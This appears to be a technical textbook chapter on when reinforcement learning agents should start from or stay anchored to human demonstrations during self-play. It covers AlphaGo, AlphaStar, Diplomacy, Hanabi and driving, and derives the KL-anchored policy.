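In rock-paper-scissors, $v$ is 0, and a player guarantees this average by choosing each option a third of the time. Suppose people play rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each. A perfect clone of their play loses 0.25 per game on average to an opponent who always plays paper. The equilibrium policy breaks even on average against any opponent, and an agent can find it without seeing a person play. However, it doesn't exploit people's tendency to play rock, so it isn't the highest-scoring policy against them.

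If a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, a player can take its policy from any of them and still secure $v$, whichever equilibrium the opponent's policy comes from. In driving or the board game Diplomacy, by contrast, an agent has to know which conventions the others follow. Demonstrations can reduce exploration in a two-player zero-sum game, but the agent doesn't need them to find out what good play is.

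Self-play doesn't always reach an equilibrium, though. An agent that learns only to beat its latest copy can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. One remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to train against a mixture of all earlier policies.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known test of starting self-play from human games comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from about 160,000 human games, then improved through self-play. The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 trained over several months.

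AlphaGo Zero used no human games. As DeepMind (2017) describes, it started from random play and beat the earlier program 100 games to 0. It had trained for three days, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), and played 4.9 million games against itself. For each move, a search guided by a neural network looked ahead through possible continuations. The network then learned to predict the eventual winner and the moves the search had chosen, which made the next search stronger.

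AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so the 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of human games. DeepMind's researchers therefore trained the same kind of network on human moves alone. It predicted human moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play network played better within 24 hours of training. Self-play can therefore outperform imitation, but this experiment didn't test whether starting self-play from human games does harm, because the network trained on human moves had no self-play afterwards.

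### How AlphaStar used human replays

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map they can only partly see. *StarCraft II* (2017), in which DeepMind's researchers introduced the game as a research environment, suggested using replays of human games to bootstrap reinforcement learning. About 20 million games are public, according to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023).

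AlphaStar, from 2019, was the first program to reach the game's top human league, Grandmaster. As described by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, it used human games in three main ways:

1. **Supervised start.** The policy learned to predict actions in 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players, and then in 16,000 games won by much stronger players. The resulting clone ranked above 84% of human players.
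2. **Penalty.** During reinforcement learning, agents paid a penalty for moving away from the supervised policy. Its size depended on the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities.
3. **Human build orders.** The researchers summarised each replay by the first 20 units and buildings a player made, together with everything that appeared later in the game. The policy received such a summary as an input. In some training games, an agent also earned extra reward for following a summary drawn at random from the human data.

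After the supervised start, AlphaStar trained in a league of current and past agents. The three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play. In another 50%, agent $A$ met a past player $B$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{(1 - w_B)^p}{\sum_C (1 - w_C)^p}$$

where $w_B$ is the share of games that $A$ wins against $B$, and $p$ sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose $p$ is 2 and there are three past players, whom $A$ beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. $A$ then meets them in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. The remaining 15% of games were against opponents that $A$ could no longer beat and against past "exploiters".

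Exploiters were agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. After joining the league, an exploiter could return to the supervised policy and look for a new weakness from there, so the starting point learned from human games was useful repeatedly.

Twelve agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips. The final agents reached Grandmaster with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of players.

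### What the human data contributed

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much human data contributed in a smaller experiment with one map, one pairing of races, no exploiters and 10 billion training steps. The table gives Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Supervised policy, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
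| Supervised start, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human build orders | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the game's own "Very Easy" bot is rated 418, so the agent without human data was worse than a bot meant for beginners.

Reinforcement learning that started from the supervised clone gained only 84 points over it without the penalty. The penalty added another 380, probably because an agent free to specialise soon loses most of the strategies it copied, much as the cloned policies in earlier sections lost their skills. Among agents that all started from human data, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a much smaller gain than the one from human data.

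The experiment covers only 10 billion steps. An agent without human data might do much better with more experience or a different exploration method.

### Why StarCraft needed human games more than Go

A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, or passes. Even two random players finish a game within a few hundred moves, and one of them wins, so the first games already provide some information about which moves are good. Both players also see the whole board, which makes it easier to search ahead.

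An AlphaStar agent chooses among about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions per game. It wins by destroying every enemy building, which would probably rarely happen in a game between two agents acting at random.

Competent agents can get stuck too. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Switching to aircraft could be a good strategy, but the agent would first have to build the right things in the right order and then learn to fly the aircraft. Until it can do all of this, it loses more often when it tries, so reinforcement learning trains it to go back to ground units. Human replays contain complete strategies, including long preparations that help only at the end.

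StarCraft strategies also beat one another in cycles. An agent that knows only a few strategies will face only those few in self-play, so a person who plays differently may beat it easily. The human build orders were partly meant to prevent this.

### TiKick: from one footballer to a team

Demonstrations for competitive games can also come from earlier self-play. *TiKick* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used recordings of WeKick, a program that won a 2020 competition in a simulated football game. WeKick was trained by imitation and league training, but it controlled only one player at a time, usually the one nearest the ball. The game's built-in rules moved the others.

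To train a policy that could control all ten outfield players, Huang and colleagues recorded 21,947 matches of WeKick against itself, or about 66 million steps. When they gave every player the same simple policy cloned from these recordings, all ten ran to the ball, because the recorded player was almost always close to it.

They solved this by adding an action that hands a player over to the built-in rules, and used it as the label for the players that WeKick wasn't controlling. This action was then so common in the data that clones chose almost nothing else. The researchers gave it less weight in the loss and penalized predicting it for the player that WeKick did control. They also dropped matches with a total reward below 3 and gave more weight to actions that led to better results than a critic predicted.

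The plain clone with the extra action won 83.4% of 500 matches against the game's built-in opponent, and the full method won 94.4%. CQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, won none. Some of the teamwork came from the game's built-in rules, since players could still hand control back to them.

The policy was also a good starting point for further learning. In five short practice scenarios, such as corner kicks, agents that started from TiKick and continued with MAPPO learned faster than agents that used MAPPO from scratch. The extra action wasn't available in these scenarios. The agents that started from TiKick reached their best score within a million steps in four of the five scenarios, not counting the steps used to train WeKick. Huang and colleagues left self-play with the full team for future work.

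### Dota 2 and Stratego without human games

OpenAI Five, a 2019 program for the team video game Dota 2, shows that learning a long and complicated game doesn't always require human recordings. Its agents started without demonstrations and trained against current and past versions of themselves. The program beat a team of professionals and 99.4% of its online opponents, though Vinyals and colleagues note that it played with simplified rules and a limited choice of characters. However, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) point out in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that the agents also received frequent hand-designed rewards. These rewards gave the agents feedback long before the end of a game, and designing them took human knowledge of Dota 2.

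The board game Stratego poses a different difficulty, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways and has to bluff about which piece is which. One of the researchers explains in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) that each bluff is worth less the more often a player bluffs.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego from scratch. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them. The second was penalized for deviating from a fixed policy, as AlphaStar was, but Ataraxos's fixed policy chose a random piece and then a random legal move for it. The penalty was strong at first and weakened during training, while the updates became smaller. This kept the agents from cycling through the same strategies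 or becoming predictable too early. During a real game, another network guesses the hidden pieces, and a search tests moves against many such guesses.

Ataraxos played 163 million training games (208 billion environment steps) on 16 GPUs in one week. It then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. DeepNash, a 2022 program that also learned by self-play, used about 30 times as many games and 500 times as much computing power without reaching the level of the best humans. Ataraxos therefore needed much less experience because of better algorithms, not demonstrations. Sokota and colleagues didn't test whether human games would have reduced the amount further.

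### Generals.io with and without a human start

Related teams tried both approaches on the video game Generals.io. Two players, mostly hidden from each other, expand their territory on a grid, and the first to capture the opponent's base wins.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, started from 347,000 human games. They kept only 16,320, all recent, fairly short and with at least one strong player, because agents cloned from this smaller set played better. Cloning took three hours on one GPU. They then added further training in stages and had each pair of agents play 2,000 games.

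| Agent | Win rate against the clone | Win rate against the previous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clone, then self-play | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| With shaped rewards | 73.6% | 71.9% |
| With several past opponents | 73.6% | 70.2% |

This controlled comparison shows that self-play improves an agent that starts from human games, but not uniformly. The first self-play agent attacked recklessly. Shaped rewards for holding more land, armies and castles than the opponent made it more careful. The last agent reached the top 25 on the public leaderboard, but won only about 10% of its games against the top five players.

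The comparison doesn't include an agent that started from scratch, but Straka and colleagues trained one a year later. An untrained agent in Generals.io hardly ever captures the enemy base, because the two bases are at least 17 steps apart. The researchers therefore began with bases 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in five stages. The agent moved to the next stage once it won 60% of its games against a random player. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

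The new agent beat the 2025 agent in 22 of 23 games and lost the other because of a connection failure. It placed first in ten weekly rankings in a row and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

This doesn't mean that the human start had held the earlier agent back, because the new agent also had a different network and trained for seven days on four GPUs, using almost 19 times as many GPU-hours as the earlier one. Its simulator ran about 78 times as fast as the old one on the same processor, and it could also run on a GPU, which was faster still.

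In another of their tests, agents with shaped rewards led those without by 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training, but by only 90 after 48 hours. The advantage of starting from human games may shrink in the same way, since shaped rewards and demonstrations both mainly help an agent early in training.

### Self-play for language models

Self-play with language models nearly always starts from human data, because the models first learn from human text. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), for example, describes a method in which one model both sets tasks and answers them. The method needs no new data, but it starts with a pretrained model and keeps a copy of that model as a reference.

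Some methods also use human demonstrations during self-play. In SPIN, which *SPADE* (2026) summarises, a model learns to tell its own answers from human ones. As with the discriminators in GAIL, learning stops once the two look the same, so SPIN on its own aims only to match the demonstrators.

Without human data, self-play between a task setter and a solver can also stall. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a game in which the setter gets the most reward when the solver succeeds only occasionally. The setter could, for instance, pick a random number from one to five and ask the solver to guess it. The solver would be right a fifth of the time and learn nothing. The paper's remedies are to tie the tasks closely to real material and to limit the amount of self-play. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where the rules define winning, but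 in open-ended tasks human data also helps to define which skills are worth having.

### When a human start pays

A game's length alone is a poor guide to whether self-play should start from human games. Self-play games of Generals.io last about 730 turns on average, and agents still learned from scratch with a reward only at the end. Being able to reach that reward early in training mattered more than length. Moving the bases closer together made this possible in Generals.io, and hand-designed rewards gave early feedback in Dota 2. Starting from human games is most useful when a good strategy takes a long time to produce an advantage and nobody knows how to break it into easier steps, as with aircraft in StarCraft.

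The speed of simulation matters just as much. Ataraxos's 208 billion steps would take almost two years at the 3,500 steps per second that Straka and Schmid reported for a simulator in 2025. At 10 million steps per second, the speed that Sokota and colleagues aimed for, they would take less than six hours. StarCraft II takes far more computing power to simulate. AlphaStar's twelve agents needed 192,000 matches running at the same time, on the equivalent of about 50,000 processor cores. A robot that learns in the real world can't gather experience faster than real time.

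Where good recordings of human games already exist, it takes little time to try starting self-play from a policy cloned from them. In Generals.io, the cloning took three hours. The AlphaStar results suggest also penalizing the agent for departing from the cloned policy, since self-play that only started from the clone improved on it only slightly. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play from scratch may be simpler if the simulator is fast and there is a way to make early wins likely.

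## Keeping self-play close to human conventions

In a game that requires coordination, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can play perfectly with copies of itself and still fail with people.

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each driver keeps to their own left or right, and both earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. If the other driver keeps left with probability $p$, keeping left earns $p$ on average and keeping right earns $1-p$, so left is better whenever $p$ is above one half. Agents that start at random settle on whichever side is more common early in training. By symmetry, about half of all training runs should end on each side.

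Each outcome is a convention, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate. Both receive the full reward and have a Nash gap of zero, so the training results don't show which one people use. An agent that has learned to keep right receives no reward in a country where people keep left, and more self-play won't change that, but a single observation of real traffic would. Demonstrations therefore serve a different purpose here than in Buzzwire or StarCraft, since they select among solutions that the agents could find without help.

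### Adding a few observed actions

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, studied a larger traffic game. Ten agents drive around a grid, and each sees only its surroundings and the position of its goal. An agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, and loses 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Across 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent from one group earned much less when it joined a group that drove on the other side.

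Their remedy, observationally augmented self-play (OSP), adds a small set $D_i$ of observed state-action pairs to each agent's objective:

$$J_i = \text{expected return of agent } i + \lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

The second term is ordinary behaviour cloning. All ten agents train together in simulation, each with its own small set of observations of the group that the new agent will join. These observations steer the whole simulated group towards the right convention, and the agents learn everything else through self-play, such as how to reach a goal without hitting a wall.

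In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough for an agent trained this way to earn nearly as much reward as agents that had trained together from the start. Cloning the same observations without self-play didn't produce a usable driver.

OSP's guarantee covers a simpler procedure than OSP itself. Two players start with random policies, except that in every observed state they take the observed action. They then take turns switching to the best response to the other's current policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that players who would reach the observed convention without the observations still reach it with them, and that some observations make it reachable from more starting policies. The proof assumes that this process always converges, and that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best response does too.

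In the theorem, the data only sets the starting point, because forcing players to keep copying it can create new equilibria. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Normally all five end up agreeing. If one agent must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, where each earns 3 and would earn only 1 by switching. OSP keeps its cloning term throughout training, so it could create such equilibria unless $\lambda$ falls to zero. In the experiments, $\lambda$ stayed at 1 without apparent harm.

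Two further experiments show what self-play and the observations each contribute. In the speaker and listener task also used in the MAGAIL tests, the speaker has 20 symbols for three landmarks, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 languages. Agents from separately trained pairs couldn't understand each other. A new speaker could learn the existing language by cloning alone, since it only has to match three landmarks to three symbols. A new listener also has to learn to move to the landmark, and cloning failed badly at that. OSP succeeded with relatively few observations.

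The other experiment was a Stag Hunt on an 8 × 8 grid. Catching the stag together earned each agent 5, and collecting a plant alone earned 1. Ordinary multi-agent learning didn't find joint hunting in any run, so the researchers changed the rewards to train agents that did. With a moderate number of observations of these hunters, OSP often learned to hunt under the original rewards. It then earned more than two agents trained together without observations. The data helped the agents find a better convention as well as a compatible one.

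In all three experiments the existing group consisted of trained agents that kept to one convention. People are less consistent, and OSP assumes that the group it observes already plays an equilibrium.

### Human data before self-play or after?

Some researchers have suggested letting agents invent a language through self-play and then teaching them a human one. *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compares this order with the reverse in two games. In one, a speaker uses an artificial language to describe an object with six properties, and a listener has to reconstruct the object. In the other, the speaker describes a photograph in English, and the listener has to pick it out from ten.

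Supervised learning on the human or target language worked better when it came before self-play. This order greatly reduced the number of examples the agents needed to reach 95% accuracy in the object game, and it gave higher accuracy from the same 10,000 examples in the photograph game.

A two-word language shows why the order matters. Suppose self-play has produced a language in which "ba" means triangle and "du" means square, while in the target language "ba" means square. If one example corrects "ba", both words mean square, and the agents have no word for triangle. If the agents learn "ba" before self-play, self-play then favors using "du" for triangle, because they can't win the game otherwise. Lowe and colleagues saw this pattern in a reduced version of the object game with ten words.

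But agents in the photograph game did much better when they kept alternating between supervised learning on human data and self-play than when they switched to self-play only once. Each round of self-play usually made their English worse, and the next round of supervised learning improved it by more than it had declined. AlphaStar's penalty for diverging from its clone of human play served a similar purpose.

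### Deriving the anchored policy

A penalty for leaving a clone applies the human data at every update. It also reaches further than OSP's cloning term, which covers only recorded states, because a clone gives probabilities for any state the agents visit. The clone stays fixed and serves as the anchor policy $\tau$. In a given state, let $Q(a)$ be the value of action $a$. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

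$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. To find the maximum, define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(a) = \lambda \log(\pi^*(a)/\tau(a)) + \lambda \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

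$$\lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, or

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time, so $\tau = (0.9, 0.1)$, but the second is slightly better, with $Q = (1, 1.2)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent chooses the first action with probability 0.86. At $\lambda = 0.05$, that probability drops to 0.14. If both actions were worth the same, the policy would equal the anchor at any $\lambda$ above zero. An anchored agent therefore stays close to human play unless the gain from departing is large compared with $\lambda$.

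In a game, $Q$ also depends on what the other players do, so a weak penalty may not be enough to select the human convention. Suppose both agents in the two-car game have an anchor that keeps left 90% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.5$, repeated updates lead them to keep left about 98% of the time, even if they start on the right. At $\lambda = 0.1$, agents that both start on the right stay there, because the reward for matching each other outweighs the penalty. The threshold between these two outcomes is about $\lambda = 0.18$. Starting from the clone avoids the problem in this small game, but in a long game the agents may move far from the clone before training ends.

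### Diplomacy from scratch

The board game Diplomacy is a large-scale test of these ideas. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all write their orders at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they depend on shared expectations about who will support whom and where.

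Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human data. In a two-player, zero-sum version of the game, DORA beat top human players, averaging a score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the full seven-player game, the researchers tested each kind of agent by placing one copy among six copies of another, so an equal share of the score would be 14.3%.

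*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, which learned from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot adds search to networks trained on human data. The "human start" agent in the table used almost the same learning method as DORA, but it began with networks trained on human games and drew its candidate moves from a fixed human policy during training.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's average score |
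|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored above an equal share among the weaker DipNets and below it among SearchBots. Poor play can't fully explain the shortfall, since a SearchBot among six DORAs did far worse. The last two rows are the best evidence for separate conventions, because both agents were trained with the same method and differed only in their random seed. But those results could also arise because the agents had never learned to handle unfamiliar play, which would hurt them even if their conventions didn't clash.

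### Diplomacy with a human anchor

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a human anchor to this kind of self-play and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. It builds on piKL, a search method that Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues published earlier that year. Diplodocus chooses each move as follows:

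1. A network proposes up to 30 likely moves for each of the seven players.
2. Over many rounds, every player draws a value of $\lambda$ at random from a fixed set and picks a move from the policy

$$\pi^t(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right)$$

3. The agent then plays its own move with a low $\lambda$.

Here $Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average value of move $a$ against the moves that the other players chose in earlier rounds. The temperature $\kappa$ shrinks as the search goes on, and at $\kappa = 0$ the formula becomes the anchored policy derived above. Self-play training uses the same kind of search, so the value network learns the value of positions when everyone plays roughly as people do.

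Because $\lambda$ is random, the search accounts for a mixture of players, from those who follow human habits closely to those who mostly maximise their score. For its own moves after the first turn, Diplodocus uses $\lambda = 0.0001$. With this value, a move that is better by 0.001 of the total score has its probability relative to its rival multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The anchor therefore hardly restrains the agent's own choice among the proposed moves, and its main effect is to make the agent predict human-like play from everyone else.

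In the human tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. The players knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one. The ranks below are by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
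| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus trained with different sets of $\lambda$. BRBot learned the best response to a plain clone of human players. The margins are one standard error, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best human players, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer.

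The methods differ more clearly in games against a mixed population of programs. The Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, each with a standard error of about one percentage point. Starting self-play from networks trained on human games helped very little in this game when the later training was unrestricted. An agent trained this way scored only 15%, and it predicted human moves less accurately as training went on. Restricting its candidate moves to human-like ones during training raised the score to 20%.

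### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints to help the team play the cards in order. The meaning of a hint depends largely on convention. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, cloned a policy from about 240,000 human games and used anchored search to model players of different strengths. They then trained an agent to play well with these models while staying close to the clone. During play, another search, anchored to the trained agent, corrected serious mistakes.

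With 56 volunteers of mixed ability, this agent averaged 17.2 points out of 25. An agent trained as a best response to the clone, without an anchor, averaged 16.7, and human experts playing with the same volunteers averaged 14.5. In repeated games with experts, the anchored agent scored 22.2 and the unanchored one 21.2 (p = 0.097). Neither advantage over the unanchored agent is statistically significant. Both agents used the human games, so the tests compare two ways of using the data and don't measure how much the data helped.

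Hu and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the amount of data. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which introduced a Hanabi benchmark with human-like test partners, also calls for methods that make better use of limited human data.

### Driving with 30 minutes of human data

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, June 2026) measured how much data an anchor needs. It uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second recordings of real traffic. Each recording supplies a road layout and the starting position and destination of up to 32 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. In simulation, each agent earns 1 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward has no terms for lanes, speed or right of way.

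The researchers cloned anchors from 10 minutes, 30 minutes (200 recordings), 3 hours and 30 hours of driving by the human drivers of Waymo's own cars. They then froze each anchor and trained a new policy from scratch to control every agent in the scene, using PPO with a KL penalty. Training took 20 billion environment steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and finished in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

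In the main test, the policy drove one car through 10,000 new scenes while all other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front of the policy's car and that car was moving towards it. The comparison method, SMART, is a large imitation model trained on the full dataset, which contains 52 days of driving if each recording is counted once.

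| Method | Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

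With 30 minutes to 3 hours of data, anchored self-play caused about a third as many collisions as self-play without human data, and fewer than half as many as SMART. Increasing the data from 3 hours to 30 did not clearly reduce at-fault collisions any further.

A clone that drove poorly was good enough to serve as the anchor. On its own, the clone trained on 30 minutes of data reached its destination without a collision or off-road event in only 37% of scenes. The policy learned to drive skillfully through self-play, while the clone provided information about how people tend to drive.

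The 30-minute figure leaves out the human data that self-play used for its roads, starting positions and destinations. This data came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, drawn from about 125 hours of recordings. With the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate fell from 14% with 10 scenes to 0.7% with 50,000. Maps and starting positions therefore still have to be collected, although they are cheaper to collect than examples of good driving.

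### What the anchor costs

Anchored agents drive more slowly, at a pace closer to that of human drivers. Their episodes lasted 64 steps (6.4 seconds) on average, compared with 38 steps for agents without an anchor, which tended to rush. The average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver along the route was 5.6 metres with an anchor and 13.3 metres without one.

Off-road events rose from 0.6% to between 1.1% and 1.4%, which offsets much of the gain in safety. The share of trips that reached the destination with no collision or off-road event was 96.7% without human data, 96.8% with 30 minutes and 97.3% with 3 hours. Too little data can be worse than none. With 10 minutes, the share fell to 94.1% and total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%.

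The anchor also seems to make collisions milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23% to 2%. But the severity figures are not quite consistent, because the reported shares for the unanchored policy imply an average speed change of at least 2.5 metres per second, while the reported average is 2.1.

On the 200 scenes where the test car's path crossed the most others, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% for policies anchored with at least 30 minutes of human data, and reached 4.9% for self-play without an anchor. The imitation policy SMART had a rate of 2.7%, about the same as the policies that used 30 minutes (2.6%) and 3 hours (2.8%), although Cornelisse and colleagues write that anchored self-play keeps its advantage over imitation in these scenes.

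### Recorded traffic is a poor substitute for people

None of these tests involved a live human driver. A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever happens in front of it, so a test car that slows down more than the original driver did may get hit from behind. Collisions that weren't the policy's fault rose from 0.6% without an anchor to 1.3% with 30 minutes of data and 2.5% with 10 minutes. Many real drivers would have braked, so the increase would probably be smaller in real traffic.

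Tests against replayed traffic can also make a policy look better than it is. When the researchers trained agents directly against replays, the agents' at-fault collision rate in the same kind of test fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%, lower than for any anchored policy. However, these agents collided with one another more often than agents trained by self-play did. A low collision rate with replays can come from learning to avoid traffic that never reacts.

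The researchers also repeated the 200 difficult scenes with rule-based drivers that keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The at-fault collision rate was 3.8% without an anchor, 2.8% with 30 minutes of data, 3.6% with 3 hours and 2.2% with 30 hours. The anchor still helped, but less consistently than with replays. Rule-based drivers don't behave much like people either, so the size of the benefit on a real road is unknown.

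### The penalty in the other direction

The KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the driving experiment uses it the opposite way round from the derivation above. Its penalty is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a) \log \frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The part of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$ that depends on $\pi$ is $-\sum_a \tau(a) \log \pi(a)$, which is a behaviour cloning loss with the anchor $\tau$ as demonstrator, applied in the states that the policy visits. It becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to an action people often take. The derived penalty $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$ is largest when the policy favours actions that people almost never take, and the policy can drop some human options with little increase in the penalty.

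For a single decision, the best policy under the driving penalty is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\, \tau(a)}{\mu - Q(a)}$$

where the constant $\mu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, with $\tau = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $Q = (1, 1.2)$, the human choice keeps a probability of 0.85 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.22 at $\lambda = 0.05$, compared with 0.86 and 0.14 before. The difference grows as the penalty weakens. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the human choice still has a probability of about 2%, whereas under the derived formula it has practically disappeared. The value of $\lambda$ that works with one penalty may therefore not suit the other.

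### A larger anchor

In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) had already anchored driving agents to a much stronger model, a version of SMART trained on the full Waymo dataset. The anchor takes the whole scene as input, while each agent observes only what is within 50 metres. The penalty runs in the derived direction, from the policy to the anchor. Agents also receive a reward of $\log \tau(a)$ for each action they take.

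On a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles the recordings, SPACeR scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for self-play without human data and 0.766 for the best imitation model. SPACeR's trained policy has about 65,000 parameters, one-fiftieth as many as that imitation model, and simulates traffic roughly ten times as fast. Its size and speed matter because Chang and colleagues want realistic traffic for testing other driving programs.

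The KL penalty produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding only the penalty to the task reward raised realism from 0.70 to 0.73, while adding only the likelihood reward gave 0.69. The likelihood reward, $\log \tau(a)$, discourages variety because agents can maximise it by always choosing the most common human action. The KL penalty contains the same term plus a bonus for spreading out the policy's choices. With the penalty, the agents no longer needed a reward for reaching their destination.

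The agents did almost as well with a weaker anchor, scoring about 0.73 when the researchers used a small model whose own realism was 0.64. Cornelisse and colleagues similarly found on this benchmark that 30 minutes of data raised realism from 0.680 to 0.725 and that more data added nothing. However, in the SPACeR experiments, agents anchored to an ordinary clone with local observations reached only 0.716, although the clone had learned from the whole training set. The experiments differ in the length of training, the direction of the penalty and much else, so it isn't clear why a simple clone helped so much more in one than in the other.

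SPACeR's training also relies more on recorded behaviour than it appears to. In the main experiment, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths, so the agents learned from the real human movement around them as well as from the anchor. In the 2026 experiment, the policy controlled everyone. Its small anchor also took little compute to run, which made it practical to train for 20 billion steps, compared with SPACeR's one billion.

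### Designing the conventions by hand

GIGAFLOW, a driving system that Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025, learns through self-play with no human driving data. Its designers instead built human expectations into the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine separately tuned reward terms and note that the training conditions were also randomised. They accept that this approach can produce natural and cautious driving.

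Designed rewards have advantages over cloning. An engineer can read a penalty for leaving the lane, change its size and apply it in situations that no recording covers. A clone may also pass on bad habits, such as following too closely, that are hard to remove individually. But designers have to think of every convention that matters and balance the reward terms against one another, while recordings contain conventions that nobody thought to write down.

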